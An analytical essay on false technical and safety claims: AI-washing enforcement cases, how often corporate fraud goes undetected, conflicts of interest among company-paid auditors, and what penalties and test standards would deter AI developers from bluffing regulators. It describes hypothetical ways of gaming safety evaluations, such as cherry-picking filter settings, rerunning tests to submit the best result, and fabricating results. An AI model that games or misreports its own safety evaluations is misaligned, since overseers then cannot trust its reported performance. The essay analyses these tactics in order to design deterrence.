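The SEC's first cases over AI washing, in March 2024, concerned two investment advisers. Delphia said it used clients' data to make its AI better at picking investments. Global Predictions called itself the "first regulated AI financial advisor" and advertised expert forecasts made by AI. According to the SEC (2024), these statements were false or misleading. Delphia paid $225,000 and Global Predictions $175,000, and neither admitted the findings. Velikodny notes that Delphia had acknowledged during an SEC examination that it had not developed the ability it advertised.

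Presto Automation sold a voice system that took orders at drive-through restaurants. The SEC's *In the Matter of Presto Automation Inc* (2025) describes two deceptions. Until September 2022, every system in use ran on another company's technology, which Presto called its own. Presto then introduced its own version and told investors that it eliminated human order-taking, but workers in countries such as the Philippines and India read the software's transcripts of customers' speech and entered every order. A more advanced version, introduced as a trial in 2023, still needed a person about 70% of the time.

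Presto also reported a "non-intervention" rate above 95% for its product. It counted only interventions by restaurant staff and ignored the workers abroad, though investors would naturally have thought the rate meant orders that no person touched. Executives recognised the problem, and one warned in January 2023 that "AI is doing NONE of the work". Presto disclosed the facts between October and December 2023, after it learned of the SEC's investigation. It said the rate for its own technology by then averaged 85%, even under its generous definition.

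Although executives had seen the warnings, the SEC charged Presto under the law that requires proof only of negligence. It imposed no fine, citing the company's cooperation and remedial efforts (SEC, 2025). The SEC also mentioned Presto's financial condition in its order. It did not publish what prompted the investigation.

Albert Saniger, founder of the shopping app Nate, faces criminal charges over a similar claim. He told investors that Nate's AI completed online purchases without human intervention, except in unusual cases. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York says in *Tech CEO Charged In Artificial Intelligence Investment Fraud Scheme* that the true automation rate was effectively zero and that hundreds of contractors in the Philippines made the purchases by hand. Prosecutors allege that he raised more than $40 million, told employees the automation rate was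 a trade secret, and restricted access to the dashboard that displayed it.

Quinn Emanuel adds that Nate allegedly prioritized investors' orders to make its service look smooth. A news article questioned the company's use of AI in June 2022, almost three years before the charges. Saniger pleaded not guilty to securities fraud and wire fraud, which each carry up to 20 years in prison. The criminal case and a parallel SEC suit were both at an early stage in mid-2026.

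The short seller Hindenburg Research exposed the truck maker Nikola in September 2020, when it accused the company of deceiving investors about its technology, including with a video in which a prototype appeared to drive along a road but was rolling downhill. In 2021, Nikola agreed to pay $125 million to settle with the SEC. A jury convicted its founder, Trevor Milton, of fraud in 2022, and the judge sentenced him to four years in prison. President Trump pardoned him in March 2025, before he had served any of the sentence.

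In the largest criminal case of 2026, prosecutors charged two former executives of iLearningEngines, which sold AI for training employees, with inventing "virtually all" of its customer relationships and revenue, according to Reuters' *Ex-CEO, ex-CFO of bankrupt AI company charged with fraud* (2026). Prosecutors allege that at least 90% of the $421 million in revenue the company claimed for 2023 was false, and that it sent investors' money to sham customers, which sent it back as payment for software. After an investment research firm published the accusation in August 2024, the share price fell by more than half, according to the law firm Debevoise's *DOJ Signals AI Prosecution Priorities with Charges Against AI Technology Company Executives* (2026). The company later went bankrupt. Debevoise notes that although prosecutors presented this as an AI case, the alleged fraud was conventional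 accounting fraud.

Another 2026 case involves conduct similar to an AI developer falsely claiming that outsiders have tested its safeguards. The SEC's *C-Hear, Inc.; Adena Harmon* (2026) alleges that a Texas software company falsely told investors that third parties were testing its main product and that the federal government had tried and failed to hack another product. The SEC is seeking penalties against the company and its former chief executive, whom it also accuses of taking about $641,000 of investors' money.

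In April the SEC settled with a payments company that had claimed for almost five years that it processed transactions through its own blockchain, a type of shared digital ledger. It had no such technology and was reselling ordinary card processing, mostly to cannabis shops, according to Orrick's *SEC settles with fintech and co-founders over allegedly fraudulent blockchain claims* (2026). Two former leaders accepted $230,464 in penalties and five-year bans from running public companies. The false claim had appeared in the company's SEC filings since October 2020, so having staff who read filings did not ensure that the SEC caught it quickly.

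The SEC is also bringing fewer cases. Brattle's *First Half of FY26 SEC Enforcement Activity* (2026) counts 92 new enforcement actions between October 2025 and March 2026, and calls this a continued slowdown. The SEC (2026) says it has shifted resources to fraud cases, which can take two years or more to produce results. In February 2025, it set up a unit whose work includes misconduct involving AI.

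### Consumer law and evidence in advance

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive marketing in the United States, has a rule better suited to technical claims. A company must have a reasonable basis for an objective claim before making it. If an advertisement promises a particular level of proof, such as a laboratory test, the company must have at least that much. The FTC therefore does not always have to prove that a product does not work, because it can show that the company lacked adequate evidence when it advertised. Under this rule, the call-centre company would need a sound measurement before publishing the 95% figure, even if the figure turned out to be correct.

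*"Operation AI Comply" 2 Years Later* (Fleischaker, 2026) reports that the FTC brought more than a dozen cases over AI washing in 2025, many over claims made to other businesses. Fleischaker, a lawyer, advises companies to keep records of their tests from the time they make a claim. Such records would also help a regulator determine whether a company chose its evidence before or after seeing the results.

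Workado sold a tool for detecting AI-written text and claimed it was 98% accurate. The website State of AI gives the actual figure as 53%, while flipping a coin would get 50% on a test with equal numbers of human and AI texts. The FTC alleged that Workado had built the detector for academic writing but sold it for general use, so a good score on essays would not have supported the claim. A 2025 settlement imposed no fine, but it bars Workado from making such claims without reliable evidence and requires it to keep that evidence.

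Evolv sold scanners to schools and stadiums, and said that its AI could detect weapons while ignoring harmless objects. In November 2024, the FTC alleged that the scanners missed some weapons and flagged harmless items such as laptops. In 2022, a student carried a seven-inch knife past one at a school and used it to stab another student. Staff can set a scanner to detect more knives, but it will then raise more false alarms. A company that reports its detection rate from a strict setting and its false alarm rate from a lenient one can therefore give two accurate figures that no single setting achieves. An AI developer could do the same when reporting on a filter for harmful requests. Evolv settled without a fine, agreed not to misrepresent its scanners' accuracy, and had to let some schools cancel their contracts.

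States have their own consumer laws. In September 2024, the Texas attorney general settled with Pieces Technologies, whose software summarises patients' records for hospital staff. Pieces had advertised that its rate of "severe hallucination", or serious invented statements, was below one in 100,000. The state alleged that the figure was probably inaccurate, and the company denied wrongdoing. Pieces paid nothing, but agreed to explain how it defined and calculated such figures or have an independent auditor assess its performance.

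Supporting an error rate that low takes a great deal of evidence. If the true rate were one serious error in 100,000 summaries, a reviewer who checked 100,000 would still have a 37% chance of finding none. The reviewer would have to check about 300,000 to cut that chance to 5%. At five minutes each, comparing that many summaries with the patients' records would take 25,000 hours. Reviewers would also have to agree on which errors were serious, and a company could lower its rate by narrowing the definition of "serious."

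### How hard the claims were to check

| Company | What brought the problem to light | Simplest way to check the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Delphia | An SEC examination | Ask to see the AI that used clients' data |
| Presto | Not public | Count the orders that workers abroad entered |
| Nate | A news article raised doubts | Read the internal dashboard |
| Nikola | A short seller's report | See whether the truck moves on flat ground |
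| iLearningEngines | A research firm's report | Contact the customers and trace their payments |
| C-Hear | Not public | Ask the supposed testers |
| Workado | Not public | Run the detector on a new mix of texts |
| Evolv | A stabbing and press reports | Carry weapons and laptops through the scanner |
| Pieces | Not public | Compare several hundred thousand summaries with patients' records |

Most of the securities cases involved a simple lie about who did the work, who owned the technology or whether a customer existed. Insiders knew the truth, and an investigator with the right records could confirm it without judging a disputed technical measurement. The three FTC and Texas cases came closer to requiring that judgment, but all ended in settlements, so no court had to decide which measurement was right.

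These cases therefore give little evidence about how well securities regulators would handle a real scientific disagreement. Suppose the call-centre company's log supported its 95% figure, but an outside tester who chose harder calls measured 85%. The SEC would have to establish which calls were representative, what counted as human help and whether the company knew its test was too easy. An agency with limited staff has good reason to instead pursue a company whose automation rate was zero. The case against Saniger, which Quinn Emanuel describes as the first over AI claims to head for trial, also concerns a rate of effectively zero.

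### Safety claims by companies that sell shares

Securities law can cover safety claims. In January 2019, a dam owned by the Brazilian mining company Vale collapsed and killed 270 people. The SEC later accused Vale of misleading investors about the dam's safety, including in its sustainability reports, and of obtaining fraudulent certificates that the dam was stable. Vale settled for $55.9 million in 2023. Velikodny treats the case as a precedent for claims about technical reliability. An AI developer that tells investors its safeguards work, knowing they don't, could face a similar charge.

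This question became more pressing in October 2026, when Anthropic filed for an IPO. Anthropic warns in the filing that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon*). The risk section is about 69,800 words long, compared with 15,600 in Meta's (Mills 2026, *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*). Chakravorti (2026) complains in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors* that the filing contains little about the risks to people other than investors, and Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that it downplays the danger "quite a lot".

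General warnings help a company defend itself, but they do not excuse hiding a known problem. In a 2021 case against Alphabet, Google's parent company, an appeals court held that a warning can mislead investors if it describes a problem as only possible when it has already happened. A developer that warned that its safeguards "may fail" could be liable if it already knew of an important failure.

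The rules for IPOs are stricter than Rule 10b-5. If the registration statement, the main document of an IPO, contains a material falsehood, investors can sue the company without proving intent or even negligence. The company's safety forecasts also lack the statutory protection that an established public company's forecasts would have. After the IPO, the company's executives must certify its regular reports, and short sellers can bet against its stock.

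Developers often present safety claims as opinions, such as "We believe our model is safe to release." The Supreme Court held in *Omnicare* (2015) that even a sincere opinion can mislead if the speaker omits important facts about the basis for it. The Court's example was a company that says it believes its conduct is lawful without consulting a lawyer. By the same reasoning, a developer could mislead investors by saying it believes its model is safe when it has never tested the safeguards.

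But securities law protects investors, and their interests can differ from the public's. Shareholders can lose no more than they invested, so they have less reason than the public to care about damage beyond what would bankrupt the company. They may also profit from a false safety claim that wins a permit, as long as nobody discovers it. If someone does, the company could lose the permit and much of its value, which would give shareholders a reason to sue, but by then the model may have been in use for years.

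## How many false claims are missed, and do company-paid auditors report honestly?

Court cases over false technical claims include only the deceptions that someone discovered. Economists have estimated how much corporate fraud stays hidden. Other researchers have tested auditors and reviewers by repeating their measurements or sending them an application that should fail.

### Who exposes corporate fraud

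Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, studied 216 alleged frauds between 1996 and 2004 at American companies with more than $750 million in assets. They started from 2,171 shareholder lawsuits and removed those that were against smaller or foreign companies, were dismissed, or settled for less than $3 million, which often indicates a weak case. They then read about 800 news articles per fraud to find out who first brought it to light. They credit Enron's exposure to the Texas edition of the Wall Street Journal, not to Sherron Watkins, the employee the press called the whistleblower.

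In 64 cases, the company's own managers or directors revealed the fraud. Of the other 152, employees exposed 17%, short sellers and financial analysts roughly 14% each, the media 13%, industry regulators such as the FDA 13%, auditors 10% and the SEC 7%. Dyck and colleagues explain that employees and industry regulators come across evidence in their ordinary work, while the SEC has to look for it.

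When Dyck and colleagues weighted each case by the fines and settlements that followed, the media's share rose to 24%. They do not expect the press to do much about smaller or more technical violations, because journalists gain more from exposing famous companies. A misreported test of an AI filter could easily be such a violation.

### Estimating the frauds that nobody found

These shares cover only the frauds that were discovered. *How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (2023), by the same economists, estimates the rest using the collapse of Arthur Andersen, an accounting firm that audited about a fifth of large American public companies in 2001, including Enron. When the Enron scandal broke that autumn, all of Andersen's clients came under suspicion, and they had to find new auditors. The new auditors had strong reasons not to miss anything, and journalists and short sellers were also looking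 for similar frauds.

In any group of companies, the share caught committing fraud equals the share that commit it multiplied by the probability of detection. Only the share caught can be observed directly. But suppose that Andersen's clients committed fraud as often as other companies did, and that the extra scrutiny exposed every fraud among them. Then the share of Andersen's clients caught is the true fraud rate, and dividing the share of other companies caught by that rate gives the normal probability of detection.

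The economists compared 353 former Andersen clients with 2,404 other large companies and counted frauds that began before December 2001 and became public by the end of 2003. Their results imply that auditors exposed 7 frauds among the Andersen clients (2.0%) and 14 among the others (0.58%). Dividing 0.58 by 2.0 gives a detection rate of about 29%. They repeated the calculation with three other measures of misconduct.

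| Measure of misconduct | Cases | Estimated share detected |
|---|---|---|
| Securities fraud that auditors exposed | 21 | 29% |
| Corrections to published accounts, except for clerical errors | 168 | 34% |
| Shareholder suits over securities fraud | 63 | 47% |
| SEC enforcement over accounting or auditing | 59 | 52% |

Their preferred estimate of the detection rate is 33%, with a 95% confidence interval of 24% to 45%. It combines the first two measures, because new auditors were best placed to find that kind of misconduct. In an average year, about 3.4% of large public companies were committing a securities fraud that later came to light. Dividing that by 0.33 suggests that about 10% were committing securities fraud, detected or not.

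The assumption that Andersen's clients were no more dishonest than other companies is fairly well supported. Those clients did not look significantly worse on any of eight measures covering 1998 to 2000. The economists repeated the comparison for 2004 to 2006, after the panic had passed, and found no significant difference between the two groups.

Nobody can check whether the extra scrutiny exposed every fraud, and it probably didn't. If it exposed only 80% of the frauds at Andersen's clients, the normal detection rate would be 0.8 × 33%, or about 26%. The Enron scandal also made auditors more careful at other companies, which would push the estimated detection rate above the normal rate. Both errors mean more fraud stays hidden than the study suggests.

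The estimate could also be wrong in the other direction. A nervous new auditor might insist on correcting accounts that a calmer one would have accepted, and the count for Andersen's clients would then include some mere disagreements. The preferred estimate is vulnerable to this because it rests mostly on corrected accounts, and companies can correct their accounts without having deceived anyone. For shareholder suits over fraud, the estimate is closer to half. Analysts and short sellers also study these companies' published, audited accounts for a living. Few outsiders can examine an AI developer's internal tests, so there is little reason to expect a higher detection rate for false safety claims.

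### Do rewards bring better tips?

Employees often know about a fraud but have good reason to keep quiet. In the first study by Dyck and colleagues, 82% of the named whistleblowers said their employer had fired them, forced them out or significantly changed their duties. The False Claims Act offers some compensation by giving whistleblowers 15% to 30% of the money the government recovers. Three cases in the sample had paid out $35 million, $35 million and $70 million.

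These rewards are most relevant in healthcare, where the government pays many of the bills. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds there, compared with 14% in other industries. The gap remained after the economists accounted for how heavily each industry is regulated and how many layers of management its companies have. But the rewards were not assigned at random, and employees who see patients suffer may have other reasons to speak up.

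Rewards could also attract false accusations. Dyck and colleagues looked for this by counting weak shareholder suits, meaning those that courts dismissed or that settled for less than $3 million, and found proportionally fewer in healthcare than elsewhere. But this does not measure the quality of tips, because a worthless tip may never lead to a suit. The SEC's experience shows that a reward programme can attract many bad tips as well as useful ones. The study also ends before Congress created the SEC's current programme in 2010, so it is only indirect evidence about that programme.

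Legal protection without a reward may do less. After the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 protected employees who reported fraud at public companies, their share of exposed frauds fell from 18% to 13%. Over the same period, auditors' share rose from 6% to 24%, which left a smaller share for everyone else. Among frauds that auditors did not expose, the employees' share barely changed, from about 19% to 17%. California's SB 53 offers AI companies' employees protection but no reward.

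### Violations that stayed in the FDA's files

A regulator can also discover false data without telling the people who rely on the data. In *Research Misconduct Identified by the US Food and Drug Administration* (2015), Seife and his students identified 57 published clinical trials in which FDA inspectors had found serious problems. The inspectors had found false information in 22 of them, breaches of the trial's plan in 42 and poor records in 35, according to Outsourcing-Pharma's *Study finds lax clinical practices uncovered by FDA* (2015).

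These 57 trials produced 78 articles, and Seife wrote in Slate (2015) that only three gave any hint of what the inspectors had found. Journals had not retracted, corrected or flagged the others, so readers rarely learned about problems that the government had already found. The trials are not a random sample and can't be used to estimate how often clinical trials contain false data.

One of the trials, RECORD 4, tested the blood thinner rivaroxaban. The FDA judged the entire trial unreliable because of widespread fraud, but the published results did not mention this, according to HealthDay's *Research Misconduct ID'd by FDA Often Unreported in Literature*. The French drug journal Prescrire found in June 2015 that six systematic reviews and 86 articles had cited the trial's 2009 Lancet paper. Some may have cited it critically, but doctors use systematic reviews to choose treatments, so even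 a few uncritical citations could matter.

Seife blames a gap between institutions. The FDA had no systematic way to tell scientists what its inspectors found, and authors had no formal duty to disclose it. Relias Media's *Study* reported that he wants journals to require disclosure. If an AI regulator found that a safety test was fabricated and kept the finding confidential, the developer's customers and regulators in other countries would still be relying on false evidence.

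### Auditors that the company chooses

Auditors see a company's records every year, yet they exposed only about a tenth of the frauds in the sample studied by Dyck and colleagues. One reason may be that auditors risk losing a client by exposing its fraud. They lost the client soon afterwards in half of the cases where they exposed the fraud, compared with about 15% of the cases where someone else did. The researchers found no significant evidence that exposing fraud won auditors new business.

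*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a field experiment that tested a remedy with the pollution regulator of Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Since 1996, many of the state's dirtiest factories had been required to submit a yearly pollution audit by a private firm that the factory chose and paid. The regulator recertified auditors every two years, limited each audit team to 15 factories a year, and could ban auditors who filed false reports. No firm could audit the same factory more than three years in a row.

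Despite these safeguards, auditors were probably not taking all the measurements. Factories paid about 24,000 rupees (then roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper one at a textile plant cost about 40,000.

The experiment covered 473 factories in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat during 2009 and 2010. The researchers picked about half of them at random and changed four things:

- Each factory had to use an auditor that the researchers assigned to it at random.
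- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges back-checked a random 20% of the readings. They arrived unannounced, typically within a couple of weeks, and measured the same pollutants in the same places.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The half of auditors whose readings were closest to the back-checks earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

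The other factories kept the old system. Near the end of the second year, the colleges also back-checked a sample of these factories without warning the auditors.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particles in boiler smoke, but the back-checks found that 59% did. Auditors reported 73% of their readings at between 75% and 100% of the limit, while only 19% of the back-check readings fell in that range. A reading in that range lets a factory pass without looking suspiciously clean. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit.

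At the factories with the new system, that figure fell by about 80%, to roughly 5%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported higher pollution at the factories with the new system, which gave them reason to be accurate. So the improvement did not come only from replacing dishonest firms with honest ones.

Pollution also fell, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). Most of the reduction was in water pollution and at the worst polluters, while the share of readings within the legal limit barely changed. Gujarat's regulator used its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a factory's electricity, only on factories far over the limit, so the dirtiest factories risked the most from an honest audit. The size of the effect depends partly on a few extreme readings, and it shrank to 0.11 standard deviations when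 the researchers capped the top 1%.

### Which changes made the difference?

The experiment cannot separate the effects of random assignment, central payment and back-checks, because the same factories got all three from the start. Some separate evidence suggests that bonuses for accuracy helped. Reported pollution at these factories fell through the first year, then jumped at the beginning of the second, just as the bonuses started, though something else might have changed too. Tentative evidence also suggests that back-checks helped, since auditors reported more accurately at factories under the old system if another of their clients had recently been back-checked.

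Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on one another. A factory can bribe even a well-paid auditor if nobody checks the readings. Even with checks, auditors still benefit from a reputation for leniency if factories choose them. Developers choose their auditors under Illinois's AI law, so a lenient auditor could attract more clients.

Credit ratings show a similar conflict of interest. Strobl and Xia, cited by Duflo and colleagues, compared ratings of the same companies from two agencies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the company-paid agency had more business at stake.

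The colleges did their back-checks with the same methods the auditors used, so they could detect invented readings but not flaws in the methods. Similarly, a second team that reused an AI developer's faulty grader would repeat the grader's errors.

Gujarat later adopted part of the package. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, published by J-PAL, a research network to which the four economists belong, reports that the regulator began requiring random assignment of auditors in 2015. J-PAL's *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution* says the new guidelines also require someone to double-check auditors' work. 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* reports that the regulator also acted on the recommendation to pay auditors a predetermined fee.

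### A fake hip and a fake surgical product

In 2012, reporters from the BMJ, a British medical journal, and the Daily Telegraph invented a metal hip implant based on a real one that had been recalled worldwide for safety reasons. They presented it to 14 notified bodies, the EU's private certifiers, according to Medical Xpress' *BMJ and Daily Telegraph's fake hip exposes failing European device regulation* (2012). Medindia reported that the application stated that tests had found potentially toxic levels of metal in the body, so the reviewers did not have to uncover a lie about the implant's safety.

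Notified bodies in Slovakia and the Czech Republic provisionally approved it anyway, according to Newcastle University's *Telegraph reports on undercover investigation*. A representative of one said that they were on the side of the manufacturer, not the patients. In *Manufacturers offered helping hand with EU approval*, Cohen (2012) describes visiting an organisation in Seoul, during the search for a certificate, that offered to certify medical products for use across Europe.

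Provisional approval falls short of a certificate, and a full review might have stopped the implant. The Hungarian government also disputed the reports about its notified bodies, saying an official investigation had found that none had certified the product, signed a contract or made an offer.

The reporters were looking for lenient reviewers, so their results do not show how strict the average notified body was. But a dishonest manufacturer would also look for lenient reviewers, and needs only one. If each notified body had a 90% chance of refusing a bad device, independently of the others, a manufacturer that tried 14 would have a 77% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁴) of finding one that accepted it. The EU has since tightened its rules for notified bodies, but manufacturers still choose which one to use.

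The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, ran a similar test on the ethics boards that review medical research on people. GAO's *Human Subjects Research* (2009) describes how its investigators set up fictitious companies, counterfeited documents and invented a medical device. The device was a surgical product called Adhesiabloc. Investigators based the study plan on a real product that the FDA had withdrawn from the market and sent the plan to three boards under a made-up doctor's name, according to The Scientist's *Trial safety lacking, says GAO*.

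Coast, a company that drug and device makers paid to review their trials, approved the investigators' fake study. Meier (2009) reported in *An Overseer of Trials in Medicine Draws Fire* that two competitors refused to approve the study's design. A careful reviewer could therefore reject a dangerous plan without discovering that the applicant did not exist. The investigators also fooled the federal health department, which registered a fake ethics board and accepted a fictitious company's formal assurance that it would protect research subjects, according to *HHS also faulted in GAO investigation* (2009).

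Coast objected that the GAO had itself committed extensive fraud. In a defence published in Applied Clinical Trials, Coast said that no real trial sponsor had ever defrauded it, but it could know only about frauds it had detected.

Three boards are too few to estimate how common such failures were. Even if the GAO had picked them at random, one approval in three would be consistent with anywhere from about 1% to 91% of all boards approving the study. A larger test could produce a useful figure. If a regulator planted 100 false applications and its reviewers rejected 60, the regulator would know they caught about 60% of that kind of falsehood.

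### Public inspection of company auditors

Before 2002, an American public company's managers generally chose its auditor. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act gave that choice to a committee of independent directors. It also restricted the consulting work that auditors could sell to the companies they audited. Finally, it created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, a non-profit body that supervises auditors. The board decides who may audit public companies, investigates auditors and sets fines.

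The act also required the board to inspect audit firms every year if they audit more than 100 public companies, and at least every three years otherwise. Inspectors examine the firm's files on some of its past audits. Auditors cannot be sure which files an inspector will read, so they have a reason to do the work and document it. But inspectors do not normally audit the company again, so this is a weaker check than Gujarat's second measurement.

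There is some evidence that auditors became more useful after the reform. Dyck and colleagues found that auditors' share of the frauds that outsiders or employees exposed rose from 6% to 24%. Auditors also began to expose frauds that did not involve a correction to the accounts.

Public inspection probably explains little of this rise. The study's data end in 2004, and in 2003 the board carried out only limited inspections of the four largest firms. Other changes came at almost the same time, including a new auditing standard on fraud and the independent committees. Andersen's collapse had also shown other auditors that a scandal could destroy their firms. Dyck and colleagues say they cannot separate these explanations with their data.

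Some of the rise may also have come from companies changing auditors. In the later study by Dyck and colleagues, former Andersen clients made up 13% of the companies but accounted for about a third of the frauds that auditors exposed. Three former SEC chairmen had testified in favour of making companies change auditors regularly, but Congress did not require it. The Andersen cases give that idea some support, although Andersen's clients did not know they would have to switch. A company that expected a new auditor might avoid fraud or hide it more carefully.

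## What penalties make a false claim unprofitable?

Even good auditors miss some false claims, so a penalty has to deter companies that expect to get away with lying. Economists usually start from Becker's essay *Crime and Punishment* (1974, first published in 1968). He assumed that people commit an offence when they expect to gain more from it than from any other use of their time and money.

### The expected penalty

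Suppose a false claim brings a company a gain G, and with probability p the government discovers the lie and imposes a penalty F. If the company keeps its gain even when caught, its average profit is G − pF. Lying is therefore unprofitable, on average, when the expected penalty pF is greater than G.

The most California can fine per violation is $1 million. If false safety claims are caught as often as corporate fraud, an estimated one-third of the time, the expected fine is about $333,000, which deters only lies that would bring in less. OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $50 billion in late November 2026, according to Fortune, or about $137 million a day.

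Only part of that revenue depends on any one release, because many customers would keep paying for older models. Suppose a false claim lets a company of that size release a model 30 days early, and the model accounts for 10% of revenue. The company would gain about $411 million, before the cost of running the model. To deter the lie, the penalty would have to exceed $1.2 billion. The European Union's maximum of 3% of turnover, here $1.5 billion, would be enough. California's maximum would be enough only if the state could prove more than a thousand violations.

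One-third is probably too high for p, because a regulator that discovers a lie still has to prove it. *The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2005) multiplies the probability of discovery by the probability of proof. If a regulator detects a third of false claims and wins half of its cases, p is one-sixth and the penalty must be at least six times the gain.

Settlements weaken deterrence further. Suppose a company faces a $100 million fine and has a 60% chance of losing at trial, where each side would spend $5 million on lawyers. A trial would cost the company $65 million on average and bring the government $55 million, so both sides prefer any settlement between those amounts. Polinsky and Shavell note that the state can offset this by raising the fine, but that settlements can also keep a company's conduct secret.

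In this model, a 10% chance of a $10 million fine deters as well as a 50% chance of a $2 million one, if the company cares only about its average result. Large fines cost the government less than inspectors do, so the cheapest policy is to catch few offenders and punish them severely. However, Becker cites evidence that the number of serious crimes in American states depended more on the chance of conviction than on the severity of punishment. Companies may respond differently, but detecting a false claim can also lead to the removal of an unsafe product.

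Polinsky and Shavell generally base the ideal fine on the harm rather than the gain, and divide the harm by the probability of detection. A fine based on harm lets people continue acts that do more good than harm, such as a little pollution from a useful factory. A lie to a safety regulator seems unlikely to do more good than harm, so the penalty should at least wipe out the gain. It should also rise with the seriousness of the lie. If every false statement carried the maximum penalty, a developer that had already exaggerated one result would risk little more by inventing the rest.

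### Making bluffing unprofitable

A regulator can also discourage companies from applying with products they know to be unsafe by setting a test that such products rarely pass. *An economic theory of statistical testing* (Tetenov, 2016) works out how strict the test must be. Suppose applying costs C, permission is worth B, and an unsafe product passes by luck with probability a. A company that applies with an unsafe product expects to make aB − C, so it loses money on average when a is below C/B.

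In *Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing*, Bates, Jordan and colleagues (2022) describe a company that can pay $10 million for a trial of a drug it knows to be useless. The drug has a 5% chance of passing. The company loses $5 million on average if approval is worth $100 million, but gains $40 million on average if approval is worth $1 billion. If there were 20 useless drugs for every effective one, and effective drugs passed 80% of the time, 56% of the approved drugs would be useless. To make such trials unprofitable when approval is worth $1 billion, the regulator would have to lower a useless drug's chance of passing below 1%.

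The same test can therefore be strict enough for an ordinary product but too lenient for a very profitable one. Tetenov's *Statistical decision theory with economic incentives* (2017) uses average costs and profits to put the highest safe pass rate at 14.9% for an average drug in its final stage of trials and 2.7% for one in the top tenth by sales.

Bates and colleagues applied the rule to simplified versions of the FDA's standards, assuming that trials cost $50 million in total. When a drug needs two successful trials, a placebo passes only 0.0625% of the time, so submitting one loses money on average even if approval would bring $10 billion in profit. If approval would bring $100 billion, submitting a placebo makes $13 million on average. Under a much looser standard, which requires only one success in two trials, it makes $444 million on average when approval would bring $10 billion. The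 FDA is usually stricter, but it approved the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab after one successful trial and one unsuccessful one.

A stricter test also rejects more good products. Tetenov shows that a regulator with some idea of how many good and bad applicants to expect should set a more lenient threshold than C/B, accepting a few slightly bad products in order to accept more good ones. Hossain, Chen and Chen (2025), in *Strategic Hypothesis Testing*, also model a regulator that balances accepting bad products against rejecting good ones while companies respond to its threshold, and they check the model against drug approval data.

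The cost of applying, C, could be small for frontier AI. Training costs don't count if the developer has already paid them when it decides whether to apply. If the safety tests cost $1 million and permission is worth $1 billion, applying with an unsafe model is unprofitable only if the model passes less than 0.1% of the time. Probably no current test of a frontier model is that reliable. The regulator could raise C by charging a fee that rejected applicants lose, but this might also keep out small companies with safe models.

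### Adding a later penalty

The test can be less strict if companies also risk punishment later. Suppose that when an unsafe product passes, the regulator has probability p of discovering the bluff and imposing a penalty F. A bluffing company then expects to make a(B − pF) − C, so bluffing loses money when a, the chance that an unsafe product passes, is below C/(B − pF). The table uses an application cost (C) of $10 million, a permission value (B) of $1 billion and a one-third chance of detection (p).

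| Later penalty | Expected penalty if the product passes | Pass rate below which bluffing loses money |
|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 1% |
| $1 million | $333,000 | 1% |
| $1.5 billion | $500 million | 2% |
| $2.7 billion | $900 million | 10% |
| $3 billion | $1 billion | Any |

A $1 million fine would do almost nothing to deter bluffing. A $3 billion penalty would deter it no matter which test the regulator used, but the regulator would still need a good test to catch companies that sincerely believe an unsafe product is safe.

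*Statistical Hypothesis Testing and Private Information* (Tetenov, 2014) makes explicit that the C/B rule also assumes the test results are real. A developer that fabricates its results can pass almost every time, however strict the test is. With a set to 1 in the formula, only a penalty above $2.97 billion would deter fabrication. A strict test deters bluffing, but preventing fabrication takes large penalties, a better chance of detection, or testers the developer doesn't control.

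### Free retries

A drug company has to pay for another trial to try again, so if one bluff loses money on average, a series of them does too. An AI developer may be able to rerun an automated test for almost nothing and submit the best result. If an unsafe model passes 1% of the time and the attempts are independent, 20 private attempts give it an 18% chance of passing at least once. In the earlier example, the developer would then gain about $172 million on average from a $10 million application.

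In *A model of multiple hypothesis testing*, Viviano, Wüthrich and Niehaus find a similar problem when one study tests several hypotheses, and conclude that standards should be stricter when extra tests add little to the cost. If extra tests add no cost, the regulator can divide the permitted error rate by the number of tests. A permitted rate of 1% divided across 20 attempts is 0.05% for each. To do this, the regulator has to know how many attempts the developer made.

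*Principal-agent hypothesis testing under adaptive experimentation* (Chugg, Ghosh and Ramdas, 2026) extends the rule to companies that keep testing and stop whenever they choose. The method keeps a running score of the evidence, like the money of a gambler who bets that the product is good. The score starts at 1. If the product is bad, no bet is expected to make money, so the chance that the score ever reaches 100 is at most 1 in 100, however long the company keeps testing.

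A regulator could use such a score to grant permission in stages. Suppose applying costs $10 million, a limited release is worth $100 million and a full release is worth another $500 million. The regulator allows the limited release when the score reaches 20 and the full release when it reaches 100. For an unsafe model, the first stage is worth on average at most $100 million ÷ 20, or $5 million, and the second at most $500 million ÷ 100, also $5 million. The total is no more than the cost of applying, so a developer can't profit on average by applying with an unsafe model. This works only if every result counts towards the score, including the bad ones.

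### When higher penalties stop working

A company can't pay more than it has, so a $3 billion fine is no more of a threat to a start-up worth $200 million than a $200 million fine. If the chance of detection is one-third, the expected penalty is only $67 million. After a catastrophe, even the largest companies could owe more than they have. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier et al., 2025) compares AI with nuclear power, where American law caps what the industry must pay for an accident, and points out that the cap doesn't limit the harm. A fine also can't undo a pandemic, so if a false claim could lead to one, the regulator can't rely on punishing the company afterwards.

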